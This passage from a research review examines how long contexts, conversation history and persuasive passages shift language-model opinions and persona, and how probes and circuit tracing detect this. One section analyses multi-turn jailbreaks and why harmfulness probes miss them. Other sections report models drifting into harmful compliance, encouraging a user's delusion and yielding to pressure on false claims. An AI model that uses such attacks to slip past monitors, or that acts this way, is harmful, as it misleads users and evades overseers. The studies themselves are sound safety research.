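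For Grok 4 on the conservative texts, the selected sentences were sufficient but not necessary. Redundancy would also produce this result. If a book made similar points about a topic in hundreds of places and a few dozen were enough, the selected sentences would be sufficient but not necessary even if the overall framing had no effect.

The masking also removed little of each text. At 25 words per sentence, an 80,000-word text has about 3,200 sentences, so masking 200 removes about 6% of it. In the invented example from earlier sections, removing 10 of the 144 examples, or about 7%, left the probability of the trait at 0.97. An influence spread across the text would remain after a cut of this size, whether it came from framing, arguments or both.

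The result for the progressive texts was less clear. Grok 4 shifted more often as the researchers masked up to 100 sentences, but with 200 masked the rate fell to 53.4%, five answers fewer than with the full texts. Two independent samples of 30 would differ by five or more answers by chance over a fifth of the time. If the fall is real, the top 200 sentences were partly necessary on the progressive side, as well as sufficient.

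DeepSeek-V3.1's shift instead rose to 27.8%. This figure may be based on fewer answers than the others, because it matches 5 out of 18 but no whole number out of 30.

### Why the source remains uncertain

Ranking sentences by topic can miss influential ones. A passage about distrust of government, for example, might change a model's answer on gun control without mentioning guns. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly measures similarity in meaning rather than deeper relevance.

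Opinions on the ten topics also seem to have been unusually easy to shift. Across all 51 survey questions, no text changed more than 51.0% of Grok 4's stated beliefs, and no progressive text changed more than 27.5%. In the masking test, the full texts produced shifts of 90.0% and 70.0%. If an answer changes easily, it may still change when half of the influence is gone. Counting changed answers can therefore miss a large partial effect that measuring the log-odds of each answer would reveal.

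The masking may have missed a localized cause, such as the title of the work or the model's own summary of it. The reading prompt gave the title and asked the model to summarise the parts that captured the work's spirit. If the masked versions used the same prompt, a title such as *The Conservative Mind* remained in the context however many sentences were missing. The model's own summary might also have remained, and it could state in one paragraph what the book conveyed over hundreds of pages.

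The title alone is unlikely to explain the changes in opinion. The research task also named the work, but Grok 4 changed only 21.6% of its stated beliefs after researching *The Conservative Mind*, compared with 47.1% after reading it. The summary is harder to rule out. Researchers could test its effect by deleting it before asking the survey questions, or by giving a fresh copy of the model only the summary.

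Geng and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the reading, so their results don't show whether the shift would last through an hour of unrelated work. A shift that faded quickly might depend on the most recent text, but a lasting one would be harder to explain that way.

### Separating framing from redundancy

Framing and redundancy can occur together. Framing concerns what in the text moves the model, while redundancy concerns how the parts combine. If every paragraph has the same slant, for example, the framing is redundant. It is more useful to compare framing with repeated statements about the surveyed topic, because these two explanations predict different results when researchers change the text.

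| Version of the text | If repeated statements about the topic cause the shift | If framing causes the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence about the topic masked | The shift disappears | The shift remains |
| The same arguments about the topic, in neutral wording | The shift remains | The shift shrinks or disappears |
| Only sentences unrelated to the topic | Little or no shift | A shift, if there are enough sentences |

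If both contribute, all three versions should produce part of the shift. Researchers would also need to keep the length constant, for example by replacing masked sentences with neutral ones. Masking the same number of randomly chosen sentences would show whether the sentences most similar to the topic matter more than others.

Even brief framing can shift a model's stance. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with politically loaded terms and with questions that contained slanted premises. Switching between the two sides' terms moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and switching between their premises moved it by 1.14 points. In these cases, one could point to the word or premise responsible.

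The same study found that the models' answers became more liberal when a short biography identified the user as liberal. This suggests another possible explanation for a shift after reading a conservative book: the model might treat the book as a sign of the user's politics and adapt to them. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the user disagrees with the book. If the shift then disappeared, the model had probably been adapting to the user rather than adopting the book's view.

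### Evidence from newer models

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the masking test on newer models, but Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, found large shifts after much less reading. They gave models 24 everyday decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. In some trials, the models first read a passage about failures or successes that gave no reason to decide differently. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 50.5% of the time without a passage and 0.5% of the time after accounts of failures. For Claude Opus 4.7, accounts of failures lowered the rate by 40.1 percentage points and accounts of successes raised it by 42.0.

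These effects are easy to trace, because each comparison adds only one passage. They also show that a passage can influence a decision without containing relevant evidence. In a book, many such passages could have the same effect, and a search for arguments about the topic would miss them.

Another experiment includes a control that the masking test lacks. Zheng and colleagues gave five open models real Reddit opinions about housing, energy or working arrangements, and compared their effects with those of neutral passages on the same topics and on unrelated ones. On housing and energy, the opinions moved the models' preferences further than neutral text on the same topic did. On working arrangements, the results were too uncertain to tell whether they did. Neutral text raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points on average, so comparing the opinions only with an empty context would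 have included the effect of raising the topic in the opinions' measured effect.

Criticism of an option can make a model more likely to choose it. When the researchers asked models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, praise for an inferior product made the models 19.2 points more likely to choose it, and criticism of the same product made them 17.1 points more likely to. The reviews covered only features outside the requirements. Mentioning the product had far more effect than the opinion expressed about it, so a passage's stance can be a misleading guide to its influence.

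A long conversation doesn't always change a model's position. *PoliticsBench* (2026) followed eight models through four stages of political roleplay and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The average score changed by only 0.61 points from the first stage to the last. Grok's score changed the most, falling 8.44 points. These figures are averages over 20 scenarios, so opposite changes could cancel out.

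Some newer models also resist sustained pressure on factual questions. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to persuade models of false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. GPT-5-mini accepted all five claims, while GPT-5.2 accepted none over 65 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also held out. Training data overwhelmingly contradicts such claims, so this resistance may not extend to political questions.

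In a further test, Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and questioned it about the Moon landings. After extended pressure, it stopped supporting the claim that they had happened. The friendly model held out at first, and the standard model never gave in, so the change seems to have required both the personality and the pressure. An explanation based on only one of them would be incomplete, though the test covered only one topic.

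### Tracing a single persuasive passage

Researchers can trace persuasion much further when it comes from one short passage. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that four open models answered correctly until a passage argued for a wrong option. They ran a model with the passage and again with a neutral sentence in its place. Then, one component at a time, they replaced the component's output in the first run with its output from the second. Most replacements had little effect, but those for a few attention heads restored much of the probability of the correct answer.

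In Llama 3, the most important head copied whichever option it attended to. Restoring only its attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output. Sun and colleagues traced the change in attention to earlier heads that read keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer.

The researchers conclude that persuasion follows a narrow pathway through the model rather than being a diffuse failure. This conclusion is about the model's components, so the cause could still be spread across the text. If a hundred passages all influenced the same few heads, the pathway would be narrow, but no short list of passages would explain the answer. The researchers also traced only cases where the passage had changed the answer. All the experiments used multiple-choice tasks, so they do not show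 whether the same pathway operates when a model writes freely.

### Following persuasion turn by turn

In a conversation, researchers can measure a model's opinion after every turn and look for the point where it changes. But asking the question can affect the result, because the answer stays in the context. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) inserted a statement of belief, disbelief or neutrality just before an agent began a task on the web. Agents averaged 5.9 web actions after a statement of belief and about 7.3 after a statement of disbelief or neutrality. A model's answer to an opinion question could similarly influence what it does next.

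*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a way to track a model's opinion without adding questions to the original conversation. At each turn, the researchers copy the conversation, add a yes-or-no question to the copy, and record the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". They then discard the copy and continue the original. They ask three such questions per turn and average the results. "Yes" favours the persuader in all three, so a general tendency to agree would look like persuasion. Adding questions where "no" favours the persuader would help distinguish persuasion from that tendency.

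Tracking a model's confidence also reveals changes that don't show in its answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that abandoned their answer in the first or second turn lost confidence sharply beforehand. Those that abandoned it in the third or fourth stayed confident for longer, and the researchers suggest that these models' beliefs eroded gradually. When the change is gradual, the turn at which the answer changes may contribute only the last small part of the influence. Calling that turn the cause would be the same mistake as crediting the 64th example in the invented case with what the first 63 contributed.

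Averages can make these patterns hard to see. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded people's beliefs after each persuasive message and divided the results into two groups. Beliefs moved by an average of 0.039 in the 44 cases in one group and 0.437 in the 40 cases in the other. In the second group, most of the movement came early, and beliefs then drifted part of the way back. The combined average of about 0.23 describes neither group, so studies of models need to report individual conversations as well as average curves.

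### What probes for persuasion detect

Researchers can use a probe to follow a conversation without asking any questions. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B as it read invented conversations between a persuader and a listener. About 100 examples of each outcome were enough to train a probe to tell successful persuasion from failed persuasion. The researchers then applied the probe to longer and longer parts of new conversations to see when the outcome became detectable.

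In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the probe was most accurate around the middle, when people usually said whether they would give. In conversations written by AI, it was most accurate in the last one or two turns, when the listener usually made a decision. The probe's accuracy therefore seems to peak when the listener announces a decision, which may be well after the arguments that led to it. Llama was only reading other speakers' conversations, so the probe did not measure a change in Llama's own opinion.

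Jaipersaud and colleagues think the probe sometimes confused positive sentiment with persuasion. In one failed persuasion attempt, its score fell sharply when the listener refused to donate but rose again when the speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes. In the charity conversations, text after the decision also made the outcome harder to classify, so a single score for the whole conversation could miss what a score at the right turn would show.

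When a probe is used to follow a model's own beliefs, a change in its score can also be hard to interpret. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. These changes mostly affect statements related to the conversation, while representations of general facts stay stable. A changed score might therefore mean that the model would now answer differently, or only that it represents the topic differently in this conversation. Questioning the model in a copy of the conversation that is later discarded, and comparing its answers with the score, would help to tell which.

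To find out whether an early turn contributed to a later change of opinion, researchers would have to replace that turn and run the model again. Keeping the rest of the conversation fixed would measure only the turn's direct effect on the final answer. Letting both speakers write new replies after the replacement would include its indirect effects too. But the conversation might then go differently for unrelated reasons, so researchers would need to run each version many times.

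## Does drift in a conversation come from its whole history or from the latest message?

Both the history and the latest message matter, but their effects are hard to separate because each message responds to the ones before it. When researchers keep the latest message fixed and change what came earlier, models often answer differently. The difference doesn't always keep growing as the conversation gets longer, which it would if every turn added a little more influence.

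Much of the evidence concerns persona drift, in which a model moves away from the manner of a helpful assistant during a conversation.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in activation space that tracks this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role. For each character, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model fully adopted the role. They did the same for replies that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

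Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across the characters

A model's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto this direction, and a higher position means a more assistant-like reply.

To see how the position changes, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical discussion about AI. All three models stayed in the normal assistant range during coding and writing but drifted far from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever of three other models played the user.

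The researchers then used activation capping, which stops the position from falling below a set level, to test whether the position affects behaviour. Let *h* be the activation at one token, *v* the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ the position of *h* on the axis, and τ the lowest position allowed. Capping replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the activation is 2, the minimum is −3, so capping adds 3 units of *v*. Capping leaves an activation of 5 or above unchanged.

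Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama, with τ close to the default assistant's average position, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a harmful character. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously.

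The position on the axis therefore affects what the model writes. But the researchers capped every token, so the result doesn't show which part of the conversation moved the model. Capping only the earlier turns, or only the latest one, would help show this.

### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues also used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages to predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

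This counts against the simplest kind of accumulation, in which each message moves the model some distance from wherever it already was and the messages are unrelated to one another. The latest message would then explain nearly all of the change in position. At turn 15, it would explain only about a fifteenth of the variation in the position itself, because each of the 14 earlier messages would have contributed just as much. Lu and colleagues found instead that the latest message explained the position better than the change in position. They conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

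Ordinary requests can also reverse drift. In one conversation, Qwen's position dropped after a prompt told it to play a broker of illegal financial information, then returned to the assistant range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes a similar reversal. The researchers gave Gemma 3 a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. Gemma's representation of which answers were factual flipped back and forth as the speaker changed, so it followed the current role rather than both sides' accumulated arguments.

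This doesn't rule out an effect of history, because real messages are related to one another, and a distressed message usually follows other distressed messages. The regression covered all four domains, so a message may predict the position partly because it reflects what the conversation has been about.

Slow accumulation could produce a similar pair of figures. Suppose half the conversations are therapy-like and half are about coding. Each therapy message moves the model by one unit, coding messages don't move it, and each reply also varies randomly with a standard deviation of three units. Over 15 turns, the type of message would explain 47% of the variation in position but only about 1% of the change from one reply to the next, because the one-unit shift is too small to detect against the random variation between neighbouring replies. A better test would check, within one domain at a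 time, whether adding the earlier messages improves the prediction.

In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, earlier messages had an effect that the latest message cannot explain. They opened conversations with Qwen in 2,750 ways, each combining a role with an unrelated question, and followed every opening with the same 440 harmful questions. The further an opening had moved the model from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The influence came from earlier in the conversation but was concentrated there, since it started with a single instruction to play a character.

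### Drift towards a stable state

A conversation can drift a long way even if the model responds only to the latest message. Suppose we rate the emotional intensity of messages from 0 to 100. Each reply has 80% of the intensity of the message before it, plus 10 points, and the user always matches the model. A conversation that starts at 0 moves to 10, 18 and 24, and reaches 45 after ten replies. Deleting the earlier turns at that point would not change the next reply, because they affect it only through the latest message, which they helped produce.

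If the same conversation starts at 100, the intensity falls to 90, then 82, then 76. Both versions end up close to 50. A state that a process approaches from different starting points is called an attractor.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each response into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic. When two copies of the same model debated each other, the responses began in a region shared by all the models and moved towards one typical of that model. The pattern remained when the researchers stopped assigning sides, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. The models also had characteristic habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, for which a judge model scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.33 out of 1 and Qwen 3.5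 at 0.12.

One measure in the paper is weaker evidence than it appears. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divide it by the spread of the first model's own endpoints. They treat a result above 1 as a sign that the two groups are separate. But the ratio equals

1 + (spread of the other model's endpoints + squared distance between the two averages) / spread of the model's own endpoints

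so it can never be less than 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight were below 2. The repeated runs are more convincing. It would be more convincing still to disturb a conversation halfway through and see whether it returned to the same region.

When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints each reached with a copy of itself. The influence was often one-sided. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual endpoint and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano moved by an average of 0.67 and Claude Haiku by 0.27. Random variation between runs would produce some such apparent movement, and the models moved further in other directions than towards their partners.

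If a model reaches much the same state from many different openings, no particular opening is necessary to produce that state. The drift then depends partly on the model's tendencies and partly on the exchange, since each reply becomes part of the next input. An explanation that only lists passages from the conversation would leave out both.

### Keeping the latest message fixed

Researchers can measure the direct effect of earlier turns by changing them and keeping the latest message the same. This is easier with a language model than with a person. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to count individual minds in such systems, points out that a model processing the same transcript again produces essentially the same activations. A model that reads an edited transcript from the beginning therefore retains nothing from the original.

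*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports that replaying a conversation written by another model changed Gemma's representations in much the same way as one of Gemma's own conversations did. Stories presented as fiction had a far weaker effect.

The possible changes answer different questions.

| Change | What stays the same | What a different answer would show |
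|---|---|---|
| Remove earlier turns (truncation) | The latest message | The earlier turns matter, because of either their content or their length |
| Replace them with neutral text of equal length | The latest message, the length and the number of turns | The content of the earlier turns matters |
| Replace them with another real conversation of equal length (a history swap) | The latest message, the length and the general kind of content | The details of this particular conversation matter |
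| Replace the latest message | The history | The latest message matters |

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used neutral text and swaps to study long coding sessions. At various points, they made a temporary copy of the session and used it to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. In one example, the model chose Python after the real session but said it had no favourite after the filler.

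A judge model rated how assistant-like the replies were, from 0 to 3. In the main example, a session of 9,643 steps, the ratings were lower after the real history than after the filler at all 12 points tested, by an average of 0.72. When the researchers gave histories from this session to 23 models, the ratings for 17 fell by at least 0.30 points.

The drift was often present at the earliest point tested and did not grow steadily after that, which seems to be evidence against slow accumulation. However, Ding and colleagues describe contexts of about 30,000 characters, far less text than such a session would produce, so the later snapshots may not have contained much more history than the early ones.

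Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a comparable effect, so the drift seems to come from something coding sessions have in common, not from the order of events in one of them. A list of the most influential passages in the session would then be misleading, because quite different passages would have had the same effect.

Recent text could still override this history. In nearly all the models the researchers tried it on, the assistant manner returned after one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected kind of reply. Control exchanges suggest the reset did not depend on the reminder's exact wording. By contrast, replacing older turns with a summary did not reliably remove the drift.

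In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly behaviour in one turn carries over to the next. They built conversations from questions that can lead to refusals, factual errors or sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily). For each behaviour, they estimated the probability that it would occur again if it had just occurred, and the probability that it would stay absent if it had just been absent. The two add up to 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. Across three open models, the average sum was 1.31. It was highest for refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions.

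A first-order Markov chain is the simplest model of such a process, and in it each turn depends directly only on the one before. The excess over 1 is then the effect of one turn on the next, and this effect shrinks by the same factor with each further turn. For refusals, a turn would change the probability of refusing by 0.58 one turn later, 0.34 two turns later and 0.20 three turns later. Simhi and colleagues found that the second and third turns back had some influence beyond what this model allows, though much less than the latest turn.

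Some of this carryover probably comes from the questions themselves. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so even a model with no memory would tend to refuse several in a row. When they shuffled the questions, most of the carryover disappeared. They take this to mean that a change of topic weakens the influence of history, but we would also expect this result if the similarity between neighbouring questions had caused much of the original effect.

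A further test avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question after different previous turns. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sums were between 1.03 and 1.20. History still had an effect, but a smaller one than the averages for the three models had suggested.

Researchers could learn more by varying the history and the latest message in the same experiment. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10% of the time when both are neutral, 30% when only the latest message is emotional, and 20% when only the history is. If it occurs 90% of the time when both are emotional, most of the increase comes from the combination, which an experiment that varied only one of them would miss.

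### Do harmful conversations look less harmful as they get longer?

Two studies of conversations that lead a model towards a harmful answer in small steps have findings that seem to conflict about what happens inside the model. In one, a probe rated the answer less harmful as the history grew, while in the other, harmful conversations became easier to identify.

In the first study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took the final harmful answer from each conversation, kept its wording fixed, and varied how many of the most recent turns Llama 3 8B received. They repeated this with a version of the model that had extra safety training.

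The researchers trained probes on harmful and harmless single exchanges to read the activations. The probes were right about 99.7% of the time for the standard model and 99.9% for the safety-trained one. These figures may be too high, because the researchers appear to have split their data by token, so the test may have included tokens from replies also used in training.

As Bullwinkel and colleagues restored more of the history, the probes generally labelled less of the same answer as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first exchange they restored. The words of the answer stayed the same, so the history must have changed the model's activations as the model processed them.

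The researchers then merged all the earlier turns into one user message. This made almost no difference, so it hardly mattered whether the model appeared to have written part of the text itself. Preventing the answer from drawing on the model's earlier replies made the answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others. Replacing the whole history with a direct request made the answer look much more harmful.

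The researchers studied only five conversations in this detail and did not compare them with equally long harmless histories. They had trained the probes only on single exchanges, so any earlier turn, even a harmless one, might have lowered the probes' scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be responding to some difference other than harmfulness.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, used three models, three automated ways of generating harmful conversations, and harmless conversations for comparison. They tested four versions of the context:

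- **Full history:** the whole conversation up to the current user message.
- **No history:** the current user message alone.
- **Neutral history:** the underlying request, stated directly after harmless filler turns.
- **Compressed history:** the whole conversation merged into one user message.

They computed a direction for harmfulness by subtracting the average activation for harmless cases from the average for harmful ones. To measure how well it worked, they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

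AUROC rose as the conversations progressed, especially for directions computed from whole conversations. Separation was best with the full history and generally worse when the history was removed or compressed. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the rise may partly reflect more explicit requests in later turns. Comparing full history with no history gives better evidence of an effect of history than the rise does, because the current message is the same in both cases.

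Their neutral history is harder to compare with the full one because it changes the final message as well as the earlier turns. Comparing it with the same direct request sent on its own is more useful, because that isolates the effect of the filler. Directions computed after filler were less consistent than those computed from real conversations, so length and turn structure alone do not seem to explain the improvement.

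The two studies can both be right, partly because they measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how many answer tokens a probe labelled harmful, which depends on whether each score passes a fixed threshold. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose a longer history lowers the scores of harmful cases from around 0.9 to around 0.4, and the scores of harmless cases from around 0.2 to around 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels everything harmless, but every harmful case still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC remains perfect.

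The studies also examined different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answer, while Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message, before the model had replied. A model could represent the request as harmful at that point and still process its own answer much as it would harmless text. This fits Husieva and Alvarez's finding that the direction for harmfulness had little in common with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. If the two directions are largely separate, a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

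The training data for the probes differed too. A probe trained on single exchanges learns what distinguishes harmful from harmless text in that setting, which may not distinguish them late in a conversation. Training on conversations helps, but the probe may learn the style of a particular attack. This probably happened to some extent, since directions from one attack method worked only moderately well on the others.

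The apparent disagreement over merged histories may have similar causes. Merging the turns hardly changed how the answer looked in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, but it generally lowered AUROC in Husieva and Alvarez's. Although the merged text still contains everything the answer draws on, merging changes the text immediately around the token measured at the end of the user's message.

Researchers could test these explanations by applying both kinds of probe to both sets of tokens in the same conversations, and by including harmless conversations of the same length. If harmless answers also scored lower as the conversations grew longer, the drop that Bullwinkel and colleagues found would largely reflect the presence of earlier turns. If only the harmful answers scored lower, it would reflect what those turns contained.

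## Can influence be followed through the model's circuits over thousands of tokens?

Researchers have traced a single fact through a model's attention in texts of up to 20,000 tokens, but nobody seems to have done the same for an influence made up of many weak passages. Length is one difficulty. Another is that methods for tracing a model's internal steps usually keep the strongest connections and discard the rest, which works only if the discarded ones have little combined effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists incompleteness and scalability among the open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the field that develops these methods.

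### How attention adds up small contributions

Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each head's attention weights come from scores for the tokens and add up to 1. Position *j* contributes

α<sub>*j*</sub> × *W*<sub>*O*</sub>*v*<sub>*j*</sub>

to the head's output. Here α<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight, *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is a vector computed from the activation at position *j*, and *W*<sub>*O*</sub> is a matrix that determines what the head writes for the rest of the model to use. The output is the sum of these contributions over all positions.

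Suppose one token in a long context has a weight of 0.26 and 1,000 others have a weight of 0.0005 each. The strong token has 520 times the weight of each weak one. But if every token pushes the output towards the same answer by an amount equal to its weight, the strong token contributes 0.26 and the weak ones together contribute 0.50.

Weights this uneven occur in practice. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) maps the attention in one layer of a model from a question back to the preceding prompt. The colour scale is capped at 0.001 to make weak long-range links visible, although the largest weight is about 0.26.

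Small attention weights add up only if the vectors they multiply point in similar directions. If the vectors for the thousand weak tokens in the example pointed in unrelated directions, their contributions would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 0.016. Contributions from unrelated filler should mostly cancel in this way, while those from a hundred examples of one trait should add up. The attention weights alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

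### How a model condenses many examples into one summary

When a prompt lists examples of a task, a few attention heads at its last token produce vectors that encode the task, known as task vectors or function vectors. Erasing these vectors stops the model from learning the task from its context, and inserting them into another prompt can make it perform the task without any examples. To find these heads, researchers take each head's output from a prompt with correct examples, insert it into a prompt with shuffled ones, and see which heads most increase the probability of the right answer.

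In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, assembles this summary. They used five simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense, with 3 or 10 examples in each prompt. To test a connection between two positions, they replaced the information passing along it with activations from a prompt of random words and left the other connections intact.

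In the first circuit tested, information flows from each example's input to its own output, then from all the outputs to the last token. This circuit kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, naming capitals and capitalising words. It lacked connections between examples. With these added, the circuits kept at least 90% of the accuracy on all five tasks with 10 examples, and did so in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 as well.

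The model works in two steps, which Bakalova and colleagues call contextualization and aggregation. In contextualization, the lower layers add information from earlier examples to the representation of each example. In aggregation, heads at the last token in the middle and upper layers combine the examples. Most of the heads that produce function vectors belong to the aggregation step.

The summary retains little about individual examples. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information from each example with information from a different valid one, accuracy hardly changed. The last token seems to use information about the task, naming capitals, without relying on particular examples such as France and Paris. It also didn't give more weight to examples that resembled the question.

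This makes the summary much easier to locate than its sources. A researcher could erase the function vector, see the behaviour disappear, and still not know which examples had produced the vector, because many different sets of contributions can have the same sum. Splitting each head's output by position would help, since the contributions add, but by then each position already contains information from earlier ones.

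One experiment shows how much this mixing can matter. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same present and past forms, so they fit both a past-tense task and a copying task. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model was still right 95% of the time, but the simple circuit's accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary verbs. At the aggregation step, replacing the information from the seven ambiguous examples had little effect, but replacing it for the three clear ones greatly reduced accuracy, even when the replacement came from a prompt with only clear examples.

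The three clear examples carried the deciding information to the last token, but only because the ambiguous examples had changed how the model represented them. An explanation based only on the three clear examples would describe the last step correctly but miss the contribution of the other seven.

Bakalova and colleagues could see this because they treated each position separately. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that automatic methods for finding circuits usually assume a circuit is the same at every position. Such a method could find the aggregation step in a prompt with 144 examples without distinguishing the third example from the hundredth.

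### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows the steps by which a model produced one token. Unlike the graphs described earlier, which connect pieces of text, these connect parts of the model's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model as follows:

- They train a substitute for the small networks in the model's layers. It is made of features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept.
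- They run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce becomes an error node.
- They hold the attention weights fixed, so that the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
- They calculate each node's influence on the output along all paths through the graph, and remove the nodes and connections with little influence.

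The last step is necessary because about a hundred features are active at each token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens would have about a million active features. Ameisen and colleagues say that a full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt and is too large to view, particularly for longer ones.

A graph's completeness score is the share of the input to its important nodes that the graph explains. Input from error nodes and removed nodes counts as unexplained. The table gives the scores for one short prompt in which the model had to complete an acronym.

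| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default graph leaves 30% unexplained. Cutting the number of nodes from 236 to 55 lowers the score by 0.17, an average of less than 0.001 per node removed. Even in a very short prompt, then, many nodes that each have little effect together account for a noticeable share of the score.

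The loss could be much greater for a diffuse influence. Suppose one feature supplies 30% of the influence on an answer and 700 others supply 0.1% each. A graph of the 55 strongest features would cover 35.4% of the influence, and the one strong feature would look like the main cause. Covering 80% would require 501 features, and would still discard 200 that were as strong as the 500 weak ones kept. The completeness score could reveal that the smaller graph omits most of the influence, but Ameisen and colleagues do not give scores for prompts of thousands of tokens.

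The influence calculation can also overstate small contributions if it uses the absolute value of each connection, because contributions that cancel out still count. Suppose a feature receives 1 unit from a single source, 0.001 from each of 500 others, and −0.001 from each of another 500. The thousand small contributions have no net effect but get half the influence.

Grouping similar features could help with diffuse influences. Ameisen and colleagues already do this by hand, and call the groups "supernodes". If 144 examples each activated a feature for the same trait, combining those features before pruning would show their total effect as one strong node. The graph would show what kind of content influenced the model, though not which examples mattered most. In the published diagrams, however, the researchers select the parts they find most interesting and deliberately don't measure how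 much of the behaviour those parts explain.

### Explaining where the model attends

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this made the graphs "essentially useless". For example, when Claude answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

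A long context could influence a model by changing its attention patterns. In the persuasion experiments by Sun and colleagues, restoring one head's original attention pattern recovered most of the effect of restoring its whole output. A graph with fixed attention would treat the altered pattern as given and omit how the persuasive passage changed it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) provided part of the missing explanation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that is attending and one at the token it attends to. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

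In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to repeat the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". A feature representing the names of aunts and uncles partly determined where the relevant heads attended. Removing that feature's effect on the attention scores of 3% to 10% of the model's heads made Claude predict common names for aunts instead. When the researchers kept the other heads' attention fixed, they got the same result with fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, removing heads one at a time can miss redundant causes inside the model, just as removing passages one at a time can miss them in the text.

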